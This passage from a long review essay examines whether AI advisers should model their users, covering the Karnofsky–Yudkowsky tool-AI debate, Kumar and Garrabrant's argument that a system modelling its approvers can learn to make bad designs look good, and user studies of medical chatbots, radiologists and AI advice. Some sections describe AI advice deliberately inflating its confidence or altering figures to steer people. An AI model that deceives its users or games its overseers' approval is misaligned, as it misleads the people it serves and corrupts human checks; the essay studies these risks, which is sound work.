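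Karnofsky defended this kind of design in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. He suggested a program that would use a fixed, non-maximising method to print its plan in readable form and another fixed method to answer questions about the plan's effects. Yudkowsky conceded that a system might translate its thoughts for human use without reasoning about what humans understand, but he expected this to be hard and doubted a very alien planner could do it.

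One of his reasons was that a system has to choose which effects of a plan to report, and that choice has to follow what people care about. Suppose there are two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A system that doesn't know that people value music may not mention this. If it instead reports every effect of every plan, the report will be too long for anyone to finish.

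Another commenter raised a different difficulty. Showing a route is easy because people worked out long ago that a map with a line on it is useful. A system that answers questions on every subject would have to discover for itself which kind of display helps with each, so it would need a general idea of what "useful" means to people. The commenter added that if the programmers defined "useful" badly, the system would try to trick its users into accepting bad plans.

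Both objections have force against a system with no human model, but they don't show that a system needs degree 4. It could predict that people mind losing their music from a model of the typical person, or it could ask the grandmother what she would hate to lose, although she might forget something. Choosing between a map and a table takes only a rough idea of how most people read. So the exchange supports the modest conclusion that an adviser that covers every subject needs some model of its readers, because its designers can't prepare a display for every question in advance. Yudkowsky's more alarming examples all involve a system that also compares possible messages by what they will make one person believe or do.

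Such a comparison can arise without anyone programming it. Karnofsky proposed that developers run the tool, examine its plans, and keep adjusting the program until the plans looked safe and desirable. Each adjustment removes versions whose output the developers dislike. The versions that remain include those that produce good plans and those that produce bad plans with a reassuring summary. Although the printing method may be fixed within each version, the developers are still selecting it for its effect on them.

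An AI system may also lack a separation between calculating and reporting. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, contrasts traditional software, which follows precise instructions, with AI systems, which learn to achieve goals without being told how. Programmers can replace the final line of Karnofsky's code because they wrote it. A chatbot that learned to write whole answers from examples and people's ratings has no such line to replace, and language models already infer some traits of the people they talk to. Karnofsky accepted that some routes to AGI might leave no room for a tool mode, but he thought most of these would defeat the institute's approach too.

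### The transit system and the independent audit

Seven years later, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) made a broader case for keeping human models out of powerful systems. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) concerns AGI in general, including systems that learn what people want from their choices or approval. Its main argument applies to any adviser whose advice people check before acting on it.

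Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AGI to design the transit system of a new city. The engineers aren't sure it is safe, so they try it on data from invented cities, some of them very odd. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the engineers should trust it with the real city depends on whether it has a model of the people who approve its designs. If it has none, a design that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good, but if it has one, the design may look good because the system has learned what engineers like to see.

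Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 designs are good and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. They also approve 10% of the bad ones if the system has no information about engineers, and 60% if it can present a bad design well.

| System | Good designs | Good and approved | Bad and approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 40 | 36 | 6 | 86% |
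| Human model, same designs | 40 | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Human model, better designs | 80 | 72 | 12 | 86% |

The engineers are equally careful in all three cases, but in the second their approval is only weak evidence that a design is good. The likelihood ratio of "approved", the forensic expert's measure, falls from 9 to 1.5. The third row shows how a human model might help. A system that knows people hate changing buses, for example, may design better routes. With these numbers, though, it would have to double the share of good designs just to make an approved design as trustworthy as before.

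Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. His mark is then a less reliable measure of what he knows, and becomes less reliable the higher it is. An audit is informative because it is independent of the system being audited, and it loses some of that independence whenever the system learns how its auditors judge.

They admit that leaving out the human model doesn't solve the whole problem. Rejecting a strange design and repairing the system that produced it pushes later versions towards designs that get past the engineers, which is also the weakness in Karnofsky's plan. But they expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people make a repair, whereas a system trained against a model of its auditors is under pressure all the time.

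Researchers can check a program's stroke predictions against the strokes that patients go on to have, and this check doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the program persuasive. They have no such record of whether the program described the risk fairly, so they would have to ask the patients, whose answers may depend on how persuasive the description was.

### Bugs and the distance from helping to steering

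The second concern is about mistakes in the program. Suppose a programmer reverses a sign, so that the system minimises what it should maximise. A system meant to solve abstract puzzles would presumably solve them badly, but one meant to satisfy a detailed account of what people want would work against what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant use this toy example to illustrate a more general worry that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to produce them by accident.

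The same reasoning applies to manipulation. A good psychological model can help predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to different behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore consider modelling people and manipulating them very close in the space of possible designs.

Both programs rely on the fact that the woman halves her doctors' figures. One tells her that the figure is not exaggerated, and the other writes 8 instead of 4 so that she will arrive at 4. They differ in the goals their designers gave them, and a single faulty line of code could turn one into the other. But the example doesn't show how often programmers make that kind of mistake, or whether they would notice it. It also depends on information about this particular woman. A program that has only the information that patients in general tend to misread percentages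 has fewer ways to mislead any one of them.

### The cost of doing without

Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties. Information about people is the most obvious guide to what would be useful to them. Without it, someone has to restate each useful task precisely, with no reference to people. This may be possible for proving theorems, but it isn't clear how the theorems would then improve anyone's life. When people try to specify exactly what they want, they usually leave something out, which is why designers turned to systems that infer what people want.

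Human models are also hard to keep out of AI systems. A transit system is for passengers, so even the description of the task contains information about them, and a puzzle can reveal something about whoever set it. Finally, systems that model people may perform better, because some human ways of thinking are worth copying. Despite this, Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems without human models, which hardly anyone was doing. They also thought designers should decide early whether to model humans, since it is worth doing only if they do it very well.

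Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued the opposite when he and Garrabrant discussed the question in 2021. Shah accepted that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them, but objected that keeping human models out would also mean giving up human oversight of the system's reasoning. A system learns little about people when its supervisor marks only results, such as whether a predicted protein shape matches the real one, but a great deal when the supervisor also marks its reasoning steps, because the only standard available for good reasoning is a human one. Without supervision of its reasoning, the system might reach good results by a process that nobody would have approved.

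The loss is greatest for scientific tasks. Using made-up numbers, Shah guessed that supervising the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% to a system for sales and marketing. The sales system has to know about people anyway. He was happy to see AI directed towards physics and engineering rather than sales. But he doubted that systems without human models could do enough, and thought that a far more capable system of this kind might learn about people quickly once it had a reason to.

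Garrabrant answered that supervisors might learn to tell when a system is thinking about people rather than physics. He had much less hope that they could distinguish a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. A complete ban on human models might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing them. Shah was more optimistic about supervision, which explained much of their disagreement.

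The ban on human models could hardly be complete for an adviser, because explaining a risk to a patient depends on understanding her, but it could apply to part of the work. One program could estimate the woman's risk of a stroke from medical facts alone, and a separate one could explain the estimate to her. Researchers could check the estimate against medical records, and only the second program would model the patient. This keeps Karnofsky's separation of calculating from reporting, but drops his assumption that reporting is the easy part.

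### What argument can't settle

Karnofsky claimed that there was no reason to expect manipulation from a system that only reports. Viliam_Bur's patient is imaginary, but one coherent case in which such a system scores higher by manipulating someone is enough to show that the claim needs a condition. The transit example likewise shows that approval can lose its value as evidence even when the people giving it are as careful as before. Neither conclusion depends on how capable AI has become.

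It is unclear how often any of this would happen. The 60% in the table of transit designs is invented, and the problem disappears if the figure is 10% instead. Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a harmless planner and that nobody would use it to build something else. Karnofsky, by contrast, expected AGI to take roughly that form. After six weeks of emails, he attributed most of their disagreement to different intuitions.

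Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could have replaced some of their intuitions with facts. They also disagreed about the program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out. The builders could have told him, but he said only that he might look into it, and not as a high priority. Similarly, to learn how many patients would misunderstand a plain, fixed report, somebody has to give patients the report and see what they do, because nobody can work out the number from the definition of a tool.

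## Experiments in which a knowledgeable adviser failed its users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what people did with a chatbot's answers. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions on which they based their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that someone with those symptoms should consider.

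Three randomly formed groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or sites they trusted, such as the NHS website. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
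| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did. It had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, and did so in somewhat under half of its answers. So people with a search engine did at least as well as people with a chatbot that, on its own, almost always named a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

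### Two points where the answer went missing

The researchers searched every conversation for the names of medical conditions. The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models worked alone. That 69% is twice the share of people who then wrote down a relevant condition, so more of the loss happened after a chatbot had named one than before.

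Some of the earlier loss came from what people left out of their messages. The researchers read 30 transcripts in full, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message lacked details that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more detail. In two others, a chatbot wrote at length about a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One chatbot recommended calling part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other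 was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The later loss came when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. People wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so people's own judgement added very little. Two people seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

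### Patients played by a language model

Companies may test a chatbot on simulated patients to catch such failures cheaply before release. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way. They told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulations were a poor guide to which scenarios would give real people trouble. Their results were only weakly related to the real ones for courses of action, and unrelated for naming conditions.

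A simulated patient is a model of the typical reader (degree 1), and this one was wrong in a way that more simulations could not have revealed. Exam results were no better a guide to how users would do. On 236 medical licensing test questions that mentioned the same conditions, there were several cases in which a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

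### What would have helped

When a user leaves out a symptom, the adviser can ask about it. Bean and colleagues compare this with how doctors work, interviewing patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. To ask whether a headache came on suddenly, an adviser has to know that sudden onset points to a bleed, but not what the patient believes or wants.

Two similar messages received opposite advice, and fixing that requires better answers. So does fixing many of the errors about what to do, because the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time even when given the whole scenario. A chatbot that understood its users perfectly would therefore still have sent many of them to the wrong place.

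It is harder to say what would have helped people who passed over the right condition when it was on the screen. Perhaps the chatbots only had to put the most dangerous possibility first and explain which symptom pointed to it. A designer who knew that most people are bad at ranking a list of diseases could make chatbots do that for everyone. But several users mostly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Someone who asks that may already have a theory, and a good doctor would notice it and explain why stress doesn't fit. This is the closest the transcripts come to showing a need for theory of mind. The trial can't settle which remedy would work, because the researchers varied the model but not how it talked to people.

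One participant withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. This is sensible with an adviser one has no reason to trust, but better questions from the chatbot might not have helped in that case.

### Asking everyone the same questions

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) at Google randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, which differed in how they talked. The basic version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, stuck to health topics and let the user lead the conversation. Two versions followed the list of questions that medical students learn, such as where the pain is and when it began, and one of these could skip questions that didn't apply. The last two versions chose their own questions.

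All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. An answer counted as accurate if the assistant's five most likely diagnoses included the one the person later reported getting from a health professional. The two versions with the standard list were accurate in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fitting the questions to the individual therefore brought no measurable gain over a list written in advance. This strongly supports degree 2.

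The study scored the assistant's list, not what people concluded from it, so it does not show that users ended up better informed. In the Oxford trial, people chose poorly from about two suggestions, and choosing from a list of five may be even harder.

Asking questions also fails if users don't notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of small studies. The researchers first tried an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, and eight of ten participants preferred it to a version that answered at once. A second group used an assistant that answered immediately but also asked questions, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column so that the questions stood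 alone.

In a final comparison, 130 people tried this assistant and an ordinary one on their own health questions. They rated the one that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The ordinary assistant asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. The layout and the behaviour were both new, so their effects can't be separated, and the researchers measured satisfaction, not whether anyone learned anything true. Still, putting a question where people will see it requires knowing how people read a screen, which designers can learn from ten volunteers.

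### Newer models and missing facts

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then. They expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit. Breda and colleagues used a slightly later model and measured something different.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how four models from 2026 respond to incomplete messages. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI uses to evaluate models, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and had each model reply. Other language models judged the replies, where a good reply would point out that something was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question, and a bad one would give a definite answer as if the information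 were complete.

| Model | Too confident, with GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Too confident, with judges from the other three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second best when it graded its own replies and second worst when other judges graded them. Two independent clinicians read 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician accepted 52% and the other accepted 70%, while the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same replies. Depending on the judge, between about a sixth and a half of the replies were too confident.

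The test has serious limits. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened messages behind those 50 replies and found that 14 could still be answered properly. Seven did not involve a medical decision, and one of these, a request to rewrite some text, might need no caution. The stricter clinician accepted slightly fewer of the replies to medical messages with something important missing, 46%. But Afrasyab did this check alone and also served as a third human rater. In addition, 24 of the messages broke off in the middle of a word, which makes it obvious that something is missing, whereas a message from a patient who forgets to mention a stiff neck looks finished.

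The same models do not seem to lack medical knowledge, since they answered at least 92% of a set of licensing questions correctly. When Afrasyab removed the description of the patient and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question", they still picked a definite answer 10% to 20% of the time. To do better, they would have to recognise which facts an answer depends on. This is also medical knowledge, and it would be the same for every patient.

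### The same advice for two people

Some facts about the user matter even when the question is clear and the answer is correct for most people. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee, and it suggests ibuprofen. That is reasonable advice for a healthy 30-year-old, but it could be dangerous for the woman with atrial fibrillation, because ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding from her anticoagulant.

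Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how often this happens with advice on health and money. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions. Professionals in each field invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, such as income and debts. OpenAI's o3 model then scored every answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each client.

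The same answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower on health advice and no lower on financial advice. For people with few vulnerabilities, the answers were at least as safe as for the generic user. Testing answers only for an average user will therefore miss most of the danger to the people most likely to be hurt.

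Telling the chatbot more about the client helped a little. The researchers rewrote the questions to include one, three or five facts, and with more facts the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. It made no significant difference whether they used the facts that professionals considered most important or the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts matched.

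That last finding need not conflict with the Oxford transcripts, in which people left out important symptoms. The users in this study were ranking facts from a list, and a list reminds people of things they might never have thought to say. An adviser who asks the woman with the sore knee about other medicines reminds her in the same way.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI's scores against those of human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Afrasyab's clinicians give some reason to think that AI judges are too generous. The study also used few invented clients, with three at each level of vulnerability for each topic. Even if the gap is real, it comes from missing facts about a person's circumstances. Closing it would not require the adviser to guess what she believes or predict how she will react to a particular sentence.

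### Radiologists with a better-informed machine

Radiologists are experts at reading chest X-rays, whereas the people in the studies above may have been out of their depth. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from a set of 324 old cases. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, which had been trained on 224,316 X-rays, never saw the history. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

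The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Giving them its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which only the humans had, reduced their average error by 4%. An ideal combination of human and AI would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave the patient almost no chance of having the condition, and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped them when they had been unsure and hurt them when they had been confident nothing was wrong.

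Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives the AI's estimate (b) and her own reading (d) a weight of 1 each, and uses a likelihood ratio that measures how much the AI's estimate adds to what she has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b was smaller than d) and treated its estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

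An invented case shows how the mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives an estimate that is three times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. If the estimate came from a separate test, she should multiply her odds by 3 to get 3 to 4, or 43%. But the AI picked up the same shadow, and among patients whose X-rays look like this one to her, its estimate is no more common in those with the condition than in those without it. The estimate therefore adds no information, and she should stay at 20%.

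Suppose she orders treatment when the chance is above one in three. If she counts the shadow twice, she treats this patient by mistake. If she also gives the AI only half its weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by about 1.7, arrives at 30% and correctly decides not to treat. Underweighting the AI has partly protected her from the double counting. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that a radiologist who only underweights the AI, like any reader who underreacts to a report, is never worse off for having seen its estimate, whereas one who double counts can be. So a course that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more might leave them worse off in cases like this one.

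*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their estimates after an AI's recommendation, also found that they gave the AI too little weight. People may give it more weight with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This shows that they accepted more of the AI's findings, not necessarily that they became more accurate.

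Agarwal and colleagues report that, in a later analysis of their data, neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without the AI predicted who would benefit from it. That counts against building a profile of the individual (degree 3), at least from this kind of information. A system could instead ask for the radiologist's own estimate first, as with the aligned confidence scores. Some experiments go further by correcting advice for the way people are likely to misread it.

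Agarwal and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which either the AI or the radiologist decides most cases alone, depending on the AI's estimate. The designers need data on how well radiologists do at each level of that estimate, but the system needs no information about the particular radiologist on duty. This can work because everyone involved wants a correct diagnosis. A patient choosing between warfarin and apixaban could not hand over her decision so easily, since the right choice depends partly on what she wants.

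## Experiments that build a prediction of the reader into the advice

People who must make a decision themselves may still weigh advice badly, as the radiologists did. An adviser who expects this can predict what they would do without the advice and write it with that prediction in mind. This requires a model of the people being advised, though perhaps only a crude one.

### Explaining only the difference

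A program that recommends treatment A usually lists the reasons for A, but a doctor who had treatment B in mind wants to know why A is better than B. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn more when the explanation makes this comparison, and whether a program can guess B without asking.

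Participants read about an invented person and chose the best of seven exercises for that person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, does little exercise, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A specialist in exercise science on the research team compared many pairs of exercises for characters like her, and the team worked out the right answers from these comparisons.

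The program scores each exercise on how well it suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and recommends the one with the highest total. A human model then applies the same scoring formula with different weights, which the researchers estimated from ordinary people's choices. It predicts which exercise, other than the recommended one, such people are most likely to choose. For Natalie, the program recommends pilates, and the human model predicts resistance training.

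The program then compares the two exercises point by point, using the specialist's weights. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this.

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her fitness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Improves flexibility | 1.2 | 0.1 | +1.1 |
| Indoors, in a group | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The explanation leaves out the two rows where the difference is zero. It includes the point that resistance training may build more muscle, then explains why pilates does more for flexibility. A language model, GPT-4, writes the sentences and adds any missing common knowledge, such as that pilates stretches the muscles. An ordinary explanation would have covered Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences in turn, whether or not resistance training met them equally well.

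The human model came from only 100 choices by 20 people, who were right 30% of the time. It represents the average person (degree 1). The program had no information about the participant reading the explanation.

### Five groups

The researchers recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone to measure what they had learned. On four of the 14, the program deliberately recommended the mistake that people were most likely to make anyway.

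The effect size in the table, d, is the difference from the group without help, measured in units of the spread between individuals.

| Group | What participants saw | Right answers on the final questions | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Only the question | 32% | |
| Full list | The recommendation with all the reasons for it | 39% | 0.30 |
| Random rival | The recommendation compared with an exercise picked at random | 41% | 0.40 |
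| Own answer | The recommendation compared with the participant's own answer, after they gave it | 43% | 0.47 |
| Predicted answer | The recommendation compared with the likely human answer | 47% | 0.65 |

People given the full list did not do statistically significantly better than people given no help, but people given any of the three kinds of comparison did. These results may slightly overstate the program's benefit, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups that had its help but not from the no-help group.

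The more useful comparison is between the predicted-answer and full-list groups, because both received the same recommendations. The predicted-answer group scored 8 percentage points higher (d = 0.35, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.60). This is less than half a question out of five, though participants had seen only 14 explanations. Nobody has tested whether the gain lasts or whether experts would also benefit in their own field.

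People learned more without making worse decisions while they had help. The full-list group got 58% of answers right, the own-answer group 57% and the predicted-answer group 56%. The differences from the full-list group were small (d = −0.08 and −0.15, respectively) and could easily be due to chance. But anyone who had copied the program every time would have scored 71%. People ignored some of the program's good advice, and they still copied 58% of its bad advice when shown the full list of reasons. Comparing the recommendation with a predicted answer did nothing to prevent this, perhaps because the exercise it was compared with was also wrong whenever the recommendation was.

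### Did the prediction matter?

Part of the gain came from comparing the recommendation with an alternative, even a random one chosen without a model of the person. The predicted answer beat the random one by 6 points (d = 0.26), but the p-value was 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that the prediction itself helps is weak. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a random exercise still met some of each character's needs, which made it worth thinking about, whereas a random medical treatment would often be absurd. The prediction might then matter more in medicine, but they did not test this.

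No group in the experiment saw explanations that compared the program's recommendation with its own second choice, the kind many earlier systems gave. Such explanations need no data about people either. The researchers calculated that the human model picked the program's second choice about 63% of the time. Without a group that saw these explanations, it is unclear how much the data on ordinary people's choices added.

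The own-answer group offers a rough test of degree 2. These participants had just told the program their answer, so it didn't have to guess what they were thinking. They still learned no more than the predicted-answer group, and the 4-point gap in favour of the prediction could be chance. The test is imperfect because the own-answer group saw the recommendation only after answering, and people whose answer matched it received the full list of reasons instead. The own-answer group also felt less competent and less free than the predicted-answer group. The researchers liken a program that criticises every decision to a micromanager.

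The screen introduced the rival exercise as the one that "many people would choose". This was untrue in the random group, where the program had picked the exercise at random. It was only loosely true in the predicted group, because on 50 new characters the human model's first choice matched the specialist model's 60% of the time. In those cases the program showed the human model's second choice with the same wording. Participants who rejected the recommendation were more likely to pick the rival on the screen than people who had never seen it, about equally often for random and predicted rivals. A seller could presumably use the same layout to push a product. A designer could honestly write "some people consider resistance training" instead and lose very little.

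### Sounding surer than the evidence

The explanations about exercise used true facts, whereas Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, changed a number. They ran their experiments before chatbots came into wide use. Participants had four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, identifying the American city in a photograph, judging whether an online comment was sarcastic, and judging whether someone's income was high or low. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers.

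Participants moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The AI's answer was actually the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time overall, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

| Task | People alone | Advice alone | People after advice | How often people moved the pointer |
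|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% | 52% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 35% |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% | 48% |

Participants could have got about nine in ten paintings right by copying the advice, but they got only three in four right. Like the radiologists, they gave the advice too little weight, and about half the time they didn't move the pointer at all.

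The researchers therefore modelled this behaviour with two small neural networks. One predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and the other predicts how far she will move it if she does. Both use her first answer, the advice, and facts about her such as her age, education and opinion of AI. If the first network puts the chance of moving at 50%, the model gives equal probability to her first answer and the revised answer predicted by the second network.

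They then looked for a way of altering the AI's confidence that would give the best final answers according to this model. They used the formula

stated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

where A is the logarithm of the odds that the AI's answer is right. If α is 1 and β is 0, the stated confidence is the honest one. Raising β multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the AI never sounds unsure. With α at 1 and β at 1, for example, an AI that is really 60% sure claims to be 80% sure, and one that is really 90% sure claims 96%. Even when it has no idea, it claims 73%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends.

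The best β was large. The behaviour model used facts about individuals, but the formula did not, so everyone received the same exaggeration, which makes this another example of degree 1.

In the final experiment, 200 new American participants, 50 for each task, saw advice with either honest or exaggerated confidence. Those who saw exaggerated confidence improved more on nearly every task. The researchers then tried the same formula on British participants. Those who saw exaggerated confidence finished 8.5 percentage points more accurate on paintings and 1.7 points more accurate on cities than those who saw honest confidence. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was significant (p = 0.009). The gain in confidence was far more significant, as expected from a method that works by making people more confident.

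### Better decisions from a false statement

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead its users. They say that the method isn't suitable for practical use, and that they wanted to show why designers should consider how people respond to advice. Their study remains the clearest case in this literature of a false statement leading to better decisions. The program that gave an imaginary patient a stroke risk of 8 in 100, because she would halve whatever figure she was given, did the same thing.

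Exaggerating to a crowd also misleads the members who don't discount the advice. Someone who already trusts the AI will take a stated 80% at face value when the truth is 60%, which makes her less likely to look for a second opinion. The formula can't exempt her from the exaggeration.

The gain also depends on the AI being more accurate than the person. Suppose exaggeration persuades participants to switch to the AI's answer in ten more of the cases where they disagree with it. If the AI is right in 80% of these disagreements, participants gain eight right answers and lose two, but if it is right in only 40%, they gain four and lose six. In the experiments, the gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. The behaviour model also predicted that people were most likely to move the pointer when the AI was confident and wrong.

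An ideal reasoner who knew the formula could undo it and recover the unexaggerated figure. The exaggeration helps only people who take it at face value, so it may stop working as users find out about it. The researchers did not study how people's trust changes over time.

The detailed human model may not have been necessary, since the designers mainly had to know that people give advice too little weight. In another test, with paintings, the researchers replaced the varying confidence figures with one very high figure for every answer. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this constant figure, 28.5 with the fitted formula and 19.0 with honest confidence. Without the adjustment, the gains were much closer (11.2, 12.8 and 10.2), and each group had fewer than 30 people. The constant figure is a garbling of the honest one in Blackwell's terms, because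 readers can't use it to see which answers are shaky, yet it did about as well as the formula.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later proposed human-aligned calibration, which changes the stated confidence but keeps it true, though the gain in their cleanest test was small. A simpler remedy would be to report the advice's accuracy correctly. The participants heard that the advice was about 80% accurate, but the advice for paintings was right 90% of the time. If the people judging paintings heard the same 80% figure, some of them might have moved the pointer more often had they known the correct one.

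### When people follow only some of the advice

An adviser can change its recommendation without changing any of the facts. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) worked out when it should, assuming a person who has a usual way of doing things and follows an algorithm's advice only some of the time.

Suppose a route planner can recommend either of two routes to a village. The main road takes 40 minutes. A shortcut takes 34, but the driver has to leave the main road and then take a small turning. If she drives past the turning, as she would from habit, the journey takes 80 minutes. She follows each instruction 80% of the time.

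If the planner recommends the short cut, she stays on the main road 20% of the time and takes 40 minutes. The rest of the time she leaves it, and then her average is

0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 80 = 43.2 minutes.

Her average is therefore 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 43.2, or about 42.6 minutes. She would do better if the planner recommended the main road. The short cut is the best route for a driver who follows every instruction, but recommending it to her is best only if she follows each instruction more than about 87% of the time.

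Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example in which advice improves on people's usual practice by 10% if they always follow it, but leaves them 9% worse off than their usual practice would if they follow it nine times out of ten. They also prove that such a loss can be arbitrarily large. The loss arises because the advice leads people into unfamiliar situations, where their old habits work badly.

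This depends on one decision leading to another. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and makes a single treatment choice for each, the best advice is the best treatment, however often the doctor ignores it. A rejected recommendation does no harm here, because the doctor does what they would have done anyway.

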